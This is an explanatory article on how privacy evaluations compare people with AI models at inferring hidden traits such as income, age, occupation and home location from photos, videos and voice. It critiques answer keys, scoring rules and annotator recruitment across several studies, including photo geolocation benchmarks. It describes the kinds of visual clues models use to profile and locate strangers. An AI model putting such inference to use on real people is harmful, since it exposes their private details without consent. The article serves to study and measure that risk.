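# Human baselines in AI privacy evaluations: comparing people and models at inferring personal traits from the same media

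## What a human baseline compares, and a first example

Privacy evaluations of AI models measure how much a model can work out about a person from that person's photos, videos or voice recordings, including facts that the material doesn't directly show. For example, a supermarket bag on a kitchen counter can suggest which region the person lives in, and the furniture can suggest their income. Most of the models tested are vision-language models, which take images or video with a written question and reply in text.

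Some researchers also give people the same media and questions as the AI and compare the two scores. The people's score is the human baseline. Any claim that AI outdoes people at guessing a stranger's age, job or home town depends on how the researchers obtained that baseline.

### The basic terms in an invented example

Suppose ten people, the media owners, each share one photo of their living room and say whether they live in a city or in the countryside. Where they live is the hidden trait, a fact about the owner that the photo does not state and that a viewer has to infer. An item is one photo paired with one question about a hidden trait, so this example has ten items. The owners' own statements are the answer key. Six owners live in a city and four in the countryside, so the base rate of "city" is 60%.

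Three annotators (Ana, Ben and Mei) and a model each answer the ten items. Any of them may abstain by answering "unknown". In the table, C stands for city, R for countryside and a question mark for "unknown".

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | C | C | C | C | C | C | R | R | R | R |
| Ana | C | C | C | C | R | R | R | R | R | C |
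| Ben | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Mei | C | C | ? | ? | C | C | R | R | C | R |
| Majority of the three | C | C | C | C | C | C | R | R | C | C |
| Model | C | ? | C | ? | ? | C | ? | R | C | ? |

Ben said "city" ten times and was right six times. That score equals the base rate, so Ben could have got it without looking at the evidence. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer more often, regardless of the evidence.

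Mei abstained on two of the ten items and got seven of the other eight right. Mei's coverage, the share of items answered, is 80%. Mei's accuracy is 87.5% on answered items and 70% on all items, where an abstention earns nothing. Ana never abstained and has 70% accuracy on both measures. The model answered five items and got four right, so its accuracy is 80% on answered items and 40% on all items.

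The three annotators' answers can be combined into a single score in more than one way. They gave 28 answers, 20 of them correct, for an average of 71% on answered items and 67% on all items. If a majority vote decides each item instead, they get eight of the ten right. This crowd score of 80% is higher than any of them reached alone over the ten photos. The model is therefore nine points ahead of the annotators' average on answered items, level with their majority vote, and behind even Ben if abstentions count as misses. Ten photos are far too few to tell whether such gaps are due to luck.

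A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the items given to the model, under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the group. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about images, on topics other than privacy, and varied only how the people saw the image. Online participants averaged 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models tested on the same items, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition, and six scored higher than people in the second.

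Published baselines seldom come with this information. Of the 101 reports introducing tests of this kind that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 52 had no human baseline. Roughly another quarter gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Other areas of AI testing have reporting rules. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risk, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any difference from the AI's test. Developers without a baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible.

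### Three roles for people, of which one is a baseline

People also have roles in privacy evaluations that don't involve competing with the model, and their contribution is easy to mistake for a baseline.

In some studies, people's labels serve as the correct answers. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected photos from Reddit, mostly of rooms and objects rather than people, and labelled them themselves for eight traits, including income, age and place of residence. They had no time limit and could search the web. They recorded only what they could reliably extract from the image, then dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. They scored seven models against the remaining 554 labels. Even a perfect score on such a test cannot show that a model beats people, because the test includes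 only items that a person had already solved. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, make the general point that treating human labels as the truth assumes from the start that the human is better than the model.

Human labels can be wrong. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) used VISPR, a set of 22,167 photos from the image site Flickr. Three people had labelled the photos for privacy-related content, with one person per photo and about 7,000 photos each. Hrynenko and colleagues ran three small open models on the 8,000 test photos and looked at cases where all three models marked an attribute as present and the labeller had not. They checked 50 such photos by hand for each of five attributes. For age group, the models were right in 64% of the photos, so scoring them against the original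 labels would count those correct answers as errors. For gender, they were right in only 18%, often because they had assigned a gender to a statue or a drawing.

In other studies, people rate the model's output. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that read the photos, contacts, calendar and location on a volunteer's phone and produced five inferences about the volunteer. The 465 volunteers rated the accuracy of the inferences about themselves on a five-point scale, giving 48.8% the top rating and calling a further 16.7% somewhat accurate. Phone owners are good judges of whether a claim about them is true, but they made no guesses themselves, and their ratings do not show how much a stranger would have found out from the same phone. The system also chose which five inferences to present, favouring those it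 rated likely to be accurate, so there was no fixed list of questions for a human competitor to answer.

Only people who answer the items themselves, as Ana, Ben and Mei do, provide a human baseline.

One borderline design is the human study in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), in which 17 doctoral students each looked at ten images and ticked the attributes they believed a viewer could infer. The researchers compared the students' majority vote with the model's predictions. The students answered the same questions as the model, as competitors would, but there was no separate answer key to show whether their opinions about what an image reveals were right. The comparison therefore measures agreement between the students and the model, not which of them is better.

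### Why evaluators want a baseline

A model that places 80% of photo owners in the right region may be using road signs that anyone could read, or details of brickwork or vegetation that hardly any viewer would notice. If it uses what everybody can see, owners can judge the risk by looking at their photo before they post it. If it uses details that people miss, owners' judgement is a poor guide, and protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the platform or the phone's software. The model's accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but comparing it with the accuracy of people who looked at the same photos helps to.

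A model can do harm without outperforming people. Tömekçe and colleagues estimated that their labelling took about 40 hours, or $1,400 at their institution's hourly rate. OpenAI's GPT-4V processed the same photos in five minutes for $12. A company that would never pay people to study a million strangers' photos might well pay to have a model do it, even if the model were only as good as people or somewhat worse. The human baseline therefore helps assess one part of the risk, which is what a model can find that a person would not, while the number of people exposed depends more on cost.

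Poor human baselines are an old problem in AI research. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite an image-classification study whose claim to exceed human performance rested on one human annotator. They ask researchers to give people and algorithms matched trials and to run the human side like a psychology experiment, with a pilot, a suitable group of participants, attention checks and a measure of how much participants differ. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which critiques such claims about language-processing systems, found no real evidence that the models of the time were superhuman, but added that nobody could claim the opposite either without properly designed studies.

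### The everyday-video study

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the fullest attempts at a human baseline for hidden traits. Its threat model is an app provider or platform operator who holds a person's videos and wants to profile that person.

The researchers recruited contributors in China through posters on social media and paid 5 yuan for each video, up to 20 videos a person. Contributors could submit only videos they had already published on a platform such as Bilibili, TikTok or X. The researchers removed clips that hardly moved or were too blurred to use, screen recordings, edited compilations, and footage with little bearing on the owner's life, such as a concert. They kept 508 of the 623 videos, from 58 of the 63 contributors. Half of the remaining videos last less than 26 seconds, and software detected a person in about four out of five of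 them.

The questions covered seven traits. Gender had two options and age had six brackets, from 18–25 to over 65. Education had five levels. Marital status had four options: not in a relationship, in a relationship, married and divorced. Monthly income had six brackets, from under 4,500 yuan to over 50,000. Occupation was chosen from a list, which the article says had 22 options, although it names only 21. Location was a free-text answer with city, province and district.

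The test covered seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Depending on the model and the run, the input was the full video, a sample of 15 frames, or single frames one at a time. The results table covers 13 combinations of model and input. Under the prompt, the models had to infer all seven traits together, with the visual evidence for each and a level of confidence. If there was too little evidence, they had to answer "unknown" and explain why.

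For the baseline, 60 annotators each watched ten videos from ten different owners, out of 50 owners in all. They judged seven traits per video, or 70 per annotator. This produced 600 sets of answers, six for each video, which implies that the annotators covered about 100 of the 508 videos. They had the same instructions as the models and unlimited time, and like the models they could answer "unknown". After each video they explained their reasoning, named the objects that had informed it and gave each object a percentage weight. Afterwards they were interviewed about privacy, and each received 100 yuan.

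The next table compares the annotators' results with the best model result for each trait. Its figures come from Zhang and colleagues' results table, where some model figures differ from those in their text. For example, the text gives 76.86% for gpt-4o-mini on occupation, but the results table gives 45.00% and 48.33%.

| Trait | People: accuracy (%) | People: "unknown" (%) | Best model: accuracy (%) | Best model: "unknown" (%) | Model and input |
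|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.07 | 0.00 | 88.27 | 56.54 | qwen2.5-vl-72b, full video |
| Age | 55.69 | 0.00 | 72.84 | 34.15 | gemini-2.5-pro-thinking, sampled frames |
| Education | 38.01 | 0.00 | 57.22 | 28.68 | claude-3-7-sonnet, full video |
| Marital status | 47.56 | 0.00 | 88.32 | 89.57 | qwen2.5-vl-72b, full video |
| Income | 22.76 | 0.00 | 58.06 | 71.03 | gemini-2.5-pro-thinking, sampled frames |
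| Location | 31.12 | 32.72 | 45.10 | 70.43 | qwen2.5-vl-72b, full video |
| Occupation | 29.88 | 0.00 | 68.29 | 56.84 | gemini-2.5-pro-thinking, sampled frames |

The best model outscores people on every trait, by 14 points on location and by about 40 on marital status. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models "possess superhuman inferential capabilities". They infer that users cannot manage the risk alone and that the system, rather than users, should be responsible for protection. They also note that no single model combined high accuracy with high reliability.

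That reservation matters more than the headline suggests, because the table above selects the best combination separately for each trait. Across all 13 combinations and seven traits, the models beat the annotators in 52 of 91 comparisons. Twelve combinations beat the annotators on gender, but only three do on age. No combination beats them on all seven traits. The closest is gpt-4o-mini on sampled frames, which beats them on every trait except education. It answered "unknown" between 45% and 95% of the time, depending on the trait.

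The annotators chose "single" in 61.79% of cases, but it was correct in 51.63%. Answering "single" every time would therefore have scored higher on marital status than the annotators' 47.56%. On occupation, they chose marketing and sales in 16.06% of cases, although it was correct in 1.83%, and Zhang and colleagues suspect social stereotypes were the reason. Agreement between annotators was close to chance on every trait. Individual scores on occupation ranged from 6.67% to 61.11%. Neither figure can result from marking ten videos right or wrong, so it is unclear how the individual scores were calculated.

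Zhang and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign that people cannot reliably notice these risks. Agreement could also be low because many of the videos held little evidence about their owners and the annotators guessed anyway. The models' high rate of "unknown" answers is at least partly consistent with this explanation.

### Seven premises behind "the model is better than people"

We need seven premises to conclude from two columns of percentages that a model is better than people at inferring hidden traits. If any premise fails, the percentages no longer support that conclusion, but this does not show that people are better than the model.

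1. The answer key is right. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and the damage need not fall equally on people and models. In the video study the key seems to consist of what the owners reported about themselves, though the article implies this more than it states it.

2. The annotators are the relevant people. "People" in the conclusion might mean the general public, the owner's acquaintances or a trained investigator. The 60 annotators had an average age of 23, and most held a bachelor's degree, so who they were may account for some of their errors.

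3. The task was the same. This covers the media, the wording, the answer options, the time allowed and any aids such as zoom or web search. Zhang and colleagues matched the instructions, but some of the model results come from 15 frames or from single frames, while the annotators had videos.

4. The items were fairly assigned to attentive annotators. If people receive harder items than the model, or answer the last ones half asleep, their score understates what they can do. Ten videos a person is a modest load by the standards of labelling work. The written reasons should discourage careless clicking, but they also add to the effort.

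5. "Unknown" was counted alike. An accuracy of 88.32% alongside 89.57% "unknown" is possible only if the accuracy refers to answered items. On marital status, then, the best model's score describes about a tenth of its items, and the annotators' score describes all of theirs. Counting abstentions as misses changes the study's results considerably.

6. The two scores summarise the same thing. The human row is an average over dozens of people, good and bad guessers together. The figure opposite is the best of 13 model results, picked separately for each trait. An average model would be a fairer match for an average person, and the best annotator or the majority vote for the best model.

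7. The gap exceeds sampling error. Another 60 annotators, or another 100 videos, would have given somewhat different percentages. Six people judging the same video do not amount to six independent videos, and ten videos from one owner say less about owners in general than ten videos from ten owners. The gap has to be larger than the variation that these choices of people, videos and owners would produce by chance.

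## Where the correct answers come from

The main sources of correct answers about a hidden trait are the person's own report, device data, other people's guesses, fictional characters, and profiles made up for the test. Each can be wrong in a different way, and some of the errors favour either the people or the models being compared.

### Five sources and their errors

Owners usually know their own age, job and income better than anyone else, but they may misreport a sensitive fact or give today's answer for an old video. To avoid outdated answers, Zhang and colleagues defined age, marital status and income as of the video's release. They allowed location to be either the current or the permanent place of residence, so a student from Chengdu at university in Beijing has two correct answers, and the other counts as wrong if the answer key lists only one. The questions were about the person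 who made the video, who isn't always the person on screen. If a son films his mother, an annotator who correctly judges her to be in her sixties gets the age question wrong. For a trait such as leadership, an owner's answer reflects only their self-image, and their colleagues might disagree.

Phones can store GPS coordinates and a time with each photo. These records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they show where the camera was, which may not be where the owner lives. Tömekçe and colleagues used separate labels for the place in the image and the owner's residence. Coordinates don't provide correct answers for income or education. Researchers also have to strip them from the file before the test, or a model might read the location instead of inferring it.

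For fictional characters, the script gives facts such as a job or a marriage, and experts can label other traits after watching the whole series. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such labels for characters in American television dramas. The voice still belongs to an actor, whose age and accent may differ from the character's.

Wang and colleagues also built 80 composite speakers from public recordings. They began with real voices of known age, gender and accent. Experts searched audio collections for clips typical of other traits, such as a certain income or occupation. The researchers assigned these traits and clips to the speakers at random, then used voice conversion and audio mixing to make each set of clips fit one person. Because the composite speakers have no real income, a correct answer about income is one that agrees with the experts about what that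 income sounds like.

In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the correct answers come from synthetic profiles. A language model invented more than 500 social media users, each with 12 traits. The researchers set how common each value should be, and made income depend on occupation and hobbies on age. Other models then wrote life events and posts for each user and generated matching images. The answer key matches the profiles by construction, but the posts may not reflect every trait.

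### When people write the key

Comparing people with models is circular if the labels used as correct answers come from other people looking at the same media. The people being tested tend to share the labellers' assumptions. For example, if the labellers assume that a man's pink bedroom belongs to a woman, a person who answers "woman" is marked right and a model that answers "man" is marked wrong.

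Tömekçe and colleagues partly guarded against wrong labels in their 2024 image dataset by checking them against the poster's comments. In their example, a photo suggests a middle income but the comments indicate a high one, so the income label is dropped. This removes some errors, but it also removes photos that give a false impression, which are among the hardest items for both people and models. If the comments contained nothing about a trait, the labellers' guess was kept. The labellers left out any trait they could not infer from the photo.

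Some tests ask instead which attributes are present in a photo. These tests treat a missing label as "absent", so anything that only the model reports counts as a false alarm. Hrynenko and colleagues found this pattern in 2026, when their three models reported privacy attributes more often than the human labellers had. In 523 photos, all three models reported an age group where the labellers had not. If the 64% accuracy from the hand-checked sample holds for all 523, the original key counts about 335 correct answers as errors.

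A second check used the labellers' own records. In 167 of the 523 photos, the labeller had marked at least six other attributes of a visible person, such as hair colour or skin colour, so the missing age group was probably an oversight. However, the models' accuracy varied by attribute. They were correct in 70% of the checked photos for spectators, but in only 40% for a partly visible face and 22% for hair colour. Accepting the models' answer whenever they report an attribute the labeller left out would therefore correct some errors but introduce new ones.

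Rechecking only the photos where the model reported an attribute that the labeller didn't can raise the model's score but not the labeller's. A fair recheck also includes photos where only the labeller reported the attribute and some where both agreed, and the checkers aren't told who gave which answer. Even a fair recheck works mainly for visible attributes, such as whether a photo contains a face. Looking again at a photo of a living room only produces another guess about the owner's income, so the correct answer for hidden traits has to come from outside the media.

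### Wrong keys and missing evidence

A low score can mean that the answer key is wrong or that the media contain no evidence of the trait. If the owner lives in Chengdu and the key lists Beijing, the key needs correcting. If the key is right but the video shows only a cat on a bare floor, the item should be marked unanswerable.

Li and colleagues had 20 graduate students in computer science infer the 12 traits for some of the invented users in the synthetic profiles. On income, the students scored 0 out of 100 and four models scored between 0 and 2. Either the posts contained no usable evidence of income, or a correct answer had to be more exact than anyone could give. Including such a trait lowers the averages for both students and models and narrows the gap between them. Over all 12 traits, the students averaged 37.1 and Gemini, the best model, averaged 49.2 (the article gives 54.25, which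 doesn't match its own scores for the separate traits). Without income, the averages are 40.5 and 53.7, and the gap grows from 12.1 to 13.2 points.

Models' "unknown" answers are a poor guide to which items are answerable, because the rate of these answers varies widely between models. Zhang and colleagues took the high rate as a sign that many videos held too little evidence. But when given full videos, qwen-vl-plus answered "unknown" on location 5% of the time and gemini-2.5-pro-thinking 72% of the time. Keeping only the items that a model answered would also mean that the test items depended on the responses of one of the participants being compared.

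A better method is to give the media and the true answer to two or more labellers who take no part in the baseline. They look for a clue, mark where it appears, and explain how it leads to the answer. They then record whether the clue settles the answer, narrows it down or suggests a wrong one, or whether they found no clue. Knowing the answer helps them find details that an ordinary viewer would miss, but it can also lead them to see support that isn't there. The researchers should therefore attach false answers to some items and count how often the labellers find "evidence" for those. Models can suggest clues too, as long as a person can verify them, for example by checking whether a style of roof tile is confined to one region. Items without a verified clue should stay in the dataset, because a later model or a more expert viewer may find one, but they should be labelled "no known evidence"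 and scored separately.

Whether an item can be answered also depends on the tools allowed. Tömekçe and colleagues rated each label's difficulty from 1 to 5, reserving 4 and 5 for labels that required an online search. Of the 554 labels, 133 were rated 4 or 5, nearly all of them places. Annotators without web access might therefore be unable to answer up to a quarter of that test. The labelling tool also had fields for the labeller's certainty and for the source of the label: the image alone, the caption, the comments or the poster's profile. With such records, researchers can remove any item whose evidence lies outside the image.

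### How the scoring rule changes the gap

Even with a perfect answer key, researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Exact match accepts only answers that are the same as the key. Banding groups values such as ages or incomes into ranges and accepts any answer in the right range. Partial credit gives near misses some of the marks. For free-text answers, a language model can grade how similar the answer is to the key.

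Suppose five owners have incomes in five different bands, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| True band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Model's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The person is never more than one band off. The model is exactly right three times, but its other two answers are off by three and four bands. Under a common form of partial credit, an answer loses a quarter of a mark for each band of error, so its credit is 1 − |answer − truth| / 4. The person scores 0.75, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, for a total of 4.25 out of 5. The model scores 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, for a total of 3.25.

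| Scoring rule | Person | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on five bands | 40% | 60% | Model ahead by 20 points |
| Three wider bands (1–2, 3, 4–5) | 80% | 60% | Person ahead by 20 points |
| Partial credit | 85% | 65% | Person ahead by 20 points |

The answers are the same in every row, but the winner changes. Partial credit also raises the score for answering without looking at the media. Answering "band 3" for everyone scores 20% under exact match and 70% under partial credit, which is higher than the model's score.

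The right scoring rule depends on the harm. A stalker needs an address, while an advertiser may need only a region. For the owner's residence, Tömekçe and colleagues scored GPT-4V at 58.4% when it had to match the city or state in the answer key, and at 87.0% when the right country was enough. (If the key gave only a country, the country was enough under both rules.) Marking people by one rule and the model by the other could create a gap of almost 30 points by itself. Researchers should choose the rule before they see any scores, and publish exact-match results alongside any partial credit.

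Partial credit can be generous, and a percentage score doesn't show this. For health, Wang and colleagues gave half a mark for the right severity, a quarter for telling physical from mental illness, and a quarter for the right disease. Someone who hears a speaker with Parkinson's disease and answers "Alzheimer's" can still earn 75% if they get the severity right.

Grading by a language model adds another source of error. The grader may give higher scores to wording like its own, or to a fluent paragraph over an annotator's two words. Li and colleagues graded every answer with Qwen and GPT-4o, which were also among the models they tested. Tömekçe and colleagues had GPT-4 judge free-text places and occupations, then checked every decision by hand. They accepted "electronics engineer" for "electrical engineer", for example. When there are too many answers to check by hand, researchers can shorten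 them all to the same format, hide who gave each one, and have people grade a random sample.

### The HolmesEye study

The HolmesEye study, *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each chose ten of their own photos that hinted at their traits without showing them outright, though some submitted similar public images instead. The volunteers then supplied the correct answers for 12 traits. The researchers checked these answers against the photos and discussed any inconsistencies with the volunteer.

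HolmesEye runs several copies of a model in steps. A vision-language model describes each photo, then looks for connections within groups of three. A language model summarises the findings, queries the vision-language model about any trait that is still unclear, and gives the final answers.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 50 people with higher education and randomly selected 50 of the 251 profiles. The participants could look at the photos as often as they liked and use search engines. They took an average of 11 minutes 29 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 23 seconds for HolmesEye running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

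| Traits | People (%) | HolmesEye with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, region | 86.3 | 94.6 | 8.3 |
| Health, daily routine, hygiene | 78.9 | 89.8 | 10.9 |
| Income, spending power, occupation | 69.3 | 92.3 | 23.0 |
| Personality type, social activity, leadership | 67.5 | 85.6 | 18.1 |
| Average | 75.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |

The 15-point lead is the average over all 12 traits, although the article's abstract credits it to "abstract attributes". The lead is larger on the social and psychological traits.

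Most of these percentages include partial credit, so they are not shares of correct answers. Liu and colleagues used exact match only for sex. Seven traits, including income, hygiene and leadership, earned partial credit according to the size of the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the other four (age, region, occupation and personality type) on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Partial credit helps explain why HolmesEye scored 96.8% on leadership tendency but only 91.4% on sex, since a slightly wrong leadership rating still earns most of the marks, while a wrong answer on sex earns none. It also makes HolmesEye's 93.6% on income hard to interpret. On a five-level scale where each level of error deducts 25 points, a system would get that score if it were exactly right for about three owners in four and one level off for the rest.

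Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also grading answers from HolmesEye, which ran on the same model. That could have inflated HolmesEye's lead over people, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. HolmesEye still led by 10.9 points on the three health traits, where no model did the grading. It also beat people when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaging 84.7%.

The model scores in the comparison match the averages over all 251 profiles, but people judged only 50, so the models and people were apparently not tested on the same set. Liu and colleagues also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed too many people in higher socioeconomic categories. If owners overstated their status when describing themselves, this bias would raise the models' scores without any evidence from the photos.

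In the study, HolmesEye's answers were, on average, closer to the owners' descriptions of themselves than the participants' answers were. The study doesn't show how often either side was exactly right. It is also weak evidence about ordinary photo albums, because the owners had picked photos that contained clues. Much of HolmesEye's lead comes from its added steps. With a single carefully written prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 79.7% over the full dataset, only about four points above people.

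### Consent, and what stand-ins lose

A study with a human baseline shows the owner's media to strangers as well as to a company's model, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the other. An owner might not mind a computer processing a bedroom photo but object to 50 students studying it, or the reverse.

The consent form should say roughly how many annotators will see the media, whether they might know the owner, and whether they may save copies or search the web, since a reverse image search sends the photo to another company. It should also name the model's provider and say how long the provider keeps the files, whether it may train on them, and whether the researchers may run later models on them. Owners also need to know which traits the study will infer, who will see the answer key, and that if they withdraw, researchers can delete their files but can't make annotators forget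 them. Friends and children in the background have not consented, and blurring them may remove the clues the study set out to test.

These questions remain even when the photos are already public. Tömekçe and colleagues took their images from existing public collections of Reddit posts, so the posters had not volunteered for the study. The team left out sensitive traits such as race and mental health, did all the labelling themselves, and never published the labelled dataset. An ethics board approved these arrangements. The researchers still ran the photos through OpenAI's and Google's models, and gave both companies access to the data when reporting their findings. Keeping the labelling within the team protected the posters, but the same rule would have prevented the researchers from recruiting strangers for a human baseline.

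Li and colleagues used synthetic profiles because, they argue, informed consent to a test of how far privacy can be violated is paradoxical and often impossible to obtain. It is true that owners cannot know in advance what a model will find, but the video and HolmesEye studies did recruit owners. Researchers can make consent more meaningful by limiting the inferences to a fixed list of traits, letting owners refuse any of them, and showing owners the results before publication.

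Synthetic and fictional material avoids most of this exposure but makes the test less valid. Made-up photos lack many of the accidental clues found in real ones and contain mainly what their makers thought to include, which is often a stereotype. Qwen and Doubao helped generate the material in the synthetic dataset and were also tested on it. They may have done well partly because they share conventions about how a given kind of person posts.

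Replacing only the photo causes a different problem, because the answer key may no longer match it. If an owner in Norway submits a public photo of a similar kitchen in Canada, the answer key still lists Norway. A viewer who recognises the Canadian power sockets and answers "Canada" will be marked wrong, even though the photo was taken there.

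## Which people the baseline stands for, and how to recruit them

The right people to recruit depend on the privacy question, and above all on who might try to infer traits from the media. A stranger who glances at a holiday photo, a stalker who spends a weekend studying it and a detective would get different scores on the same items, so a model could beat one of them and lose to another.

### Five viewers and five questions

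| Viewer | What this viewer's accuracy measures | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Casual stranger | What owners give away to anyone who happens to see the photo | Adults from the general population, without tools |
| Motivated stranger with a search engine | What a determined person without special training can find out | Capable adults with web access, plenty of time and a reward for correct answers |
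| Trained investigator | What a client could already pay a professional to find out | Investigative journalists, detectives or expert players of location games |
| Acquaintance | What the photo adds to what friends, relatives and colleagues already know | People whom the owner nominates |
| Person assisted by a model | What an ordinary person can find out now that models are available | Ordinary adults, some working with a model and some without |

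If a model outperforms casual strangers but only matches trained investigators, it makes a professional skill cheap and widely available but finds nothing a professional would have missed. If it also outperforms investigators, photos that were once safe even from professionals no longer are. A study that recruits only casual strangers can't distinguish these two cases.

Acquaintances need a different design because they may know the answer before they see the photo, as a sister may know which town her brother lives in. Researchers can ask acquaintances the same questions before and after showing them the photo, and measure how much their accuracy changes. The photo owner's consent has to cover this procedure too.

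Human baselines for tests of general ability tend to represent one broad population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would represent a casual stranger well, but a stalker or an investigator poorly. In practice, researchers often recruit whoever is convenient. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to reporting evaluations of systems that people use together with AI, found that only three of 13 language-processing papers with user evaluations had recruited domain experts. The others used crowd workers or students, or didn't describe their participants' backgrounds.

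### The motivated intruder

The motivated stranger has an official definition. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a "motivated intruder" test. Under this test, an organisation that wants to release anonymous data has to consider whether a person who wanted to identify someone in the data would be likely to succeed.

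The ICO's intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and makes enquiries, for example by asking people who may know more about the person or advertising for them to come forward. The ICO's examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies. For valuable data, such as financial records, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or equipment, or who would commit a crime to get access. Prior knowledge also matters, because an employee might recognise a colleague on long-term sick leave in a table of absences. The definition covers motivated strangers, investigators and acquaintances, so researchers who use it still have to say which of these they recruited. The ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in UK data law in June 2025.

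The intruder test checks whether someone can work out whose record they have when it has no name on it. A human baseline for hidden traits checks whether annotators can infer something like income from a photo, and they may already know whose photo it is. The ICO treats inference separately. In its example, someone who knows that a house sold for £500,000 infers that its owner earns about £100,000 a year. That inferred income is personal data about the owner even if it is wrong. An educated guess about who an anonymous record belongs to, however, isn't a disclosure of personal data, even if the guess is correct. Data that pass the intruder test may therefore still allow accurate guesses about traits. The ICO's description of the intruder is useful for recruiting annotators, but its criterion for success doesn't apply to inferring traits.

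The ICO also includes generative AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources of information, so annotators who are not allowed to use AI no longer match the intruder it describes. Researchers still need them to measure what models can do that people alone cannot, but estimating what a determined stranger could find out today requires people who are allowed to use a model.

*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* describes a structured test of census outputs in which researchers recruited people to act as intruders. Researchers ran the test partly because a theoretical risk assessment is often not enough to persuade a court that data requested under freedom of information law should stay unpublished.

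### How the choice of people changes the result in photo geolocation

Photo geolocation means working out where someone took a photo. Researchers have compared models with crowd workers, volunteers and champions on this task, and the results differ sharply.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) built DoxBench from 500 photos they took with iPhones, mainly in six areas of California. Many show staged selfies or private homes. Their human baseline came from 268 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They define a non-expert as someone who can search the internet but has less than six months' experience of geolocation.

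Their main test of accuracy comes from California's privacy law, which treats data that place a person within 1,850 feet (564 metres) as sensitive. The workers got that close on 6.01% of the photos, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 19.73% when it could give only one address. Five of the 13 models or settings in their table did worse than the workers, and in all five the model usually gave no usable address.

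Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, used 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries. The human baseline came from eight volunteers with little or no experience of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from Street View. The volunteers included the researchers. Their median error was 3,737 km, compared with 183 km for OpenAI's o1, the best model. The researchers report the mean human error as 5,633 km in one place and 5,828 km in another.

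All 16 models in the results table had lower mean and median errors than the volunteers. Even the weakest, which named the right country for only about one image in five, would count as better than people by this standard. Eight people are too few to represent the public, and researchers are an awkward choice of participant because they may have seen some of the images while building the dataset, and they have an interest in the result.

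*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger human baseline. It took the better of the two finalists' guesses in each of 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships. These guesses averaged 4,770 points out of 5,000. The best of 23 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352, with any round without a valid answer scored as zero.

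| Study | People | People's result | Best model's result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 268 crowd workers | 6.01% of photos within 564 m | 19.73% | Model |
| Jay and colleagues | 8 volunteers | Median error of 3,737 km | 183 km | Model |
| Mao and colleagues | Better of two finalists | 4,770 points | 4,352 points | People |

Models may have overtaken ordinary people but not champions, but these studies can't establish that, because the tasks differ as much as the people do. Two of the three groups were non-experts, yet the crowd workers' median error was 37 km, apparently after Luo and colleagues had removed outliers, while the volunteers' was 3,737 km. The workers judged sharp phone photos, nearly all from one US state, and could search the web. The volunteers judged Street View images from around the world.

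The scoring differs too. Mao and colleagues give a guess *d* kilometres from the true location a score of 5000 × exp(−10*d* / 14,917). The finalists' average corresponds to an error of about 70 km, which would be a miss on DoxBench. A guess 37 km out, the crowd workers' median error, would earn about 4,877 points, more than the finalists averaged, but this doesn't show that the workers are better than the finalists.

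Mao and colleagues call the finalists' score a reference point rather than a matched comparison. Players had one minute per round and placed their guess on a map, while models had up to 40 steps to explore the scene but had to give coordinates without a map. The human score also uses the better of two guesses, which makes it higher than one expert would usually achieve.

Even "expert" can refer to people of different skill levels. Jay and colleagues also report that a model which could request further views of the scene needed only three guesses to beat players in GeoGuessr's Champion Division, the top 0.01% of competitive players. That result dates from early 2025 and comes from much older models than the ones that later fell short of the world finalists. The two results are compatible because Jay and colleagues took the players' error from an earlier study, and the better of two world finalists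 is a higher standard than a typical member of the division.

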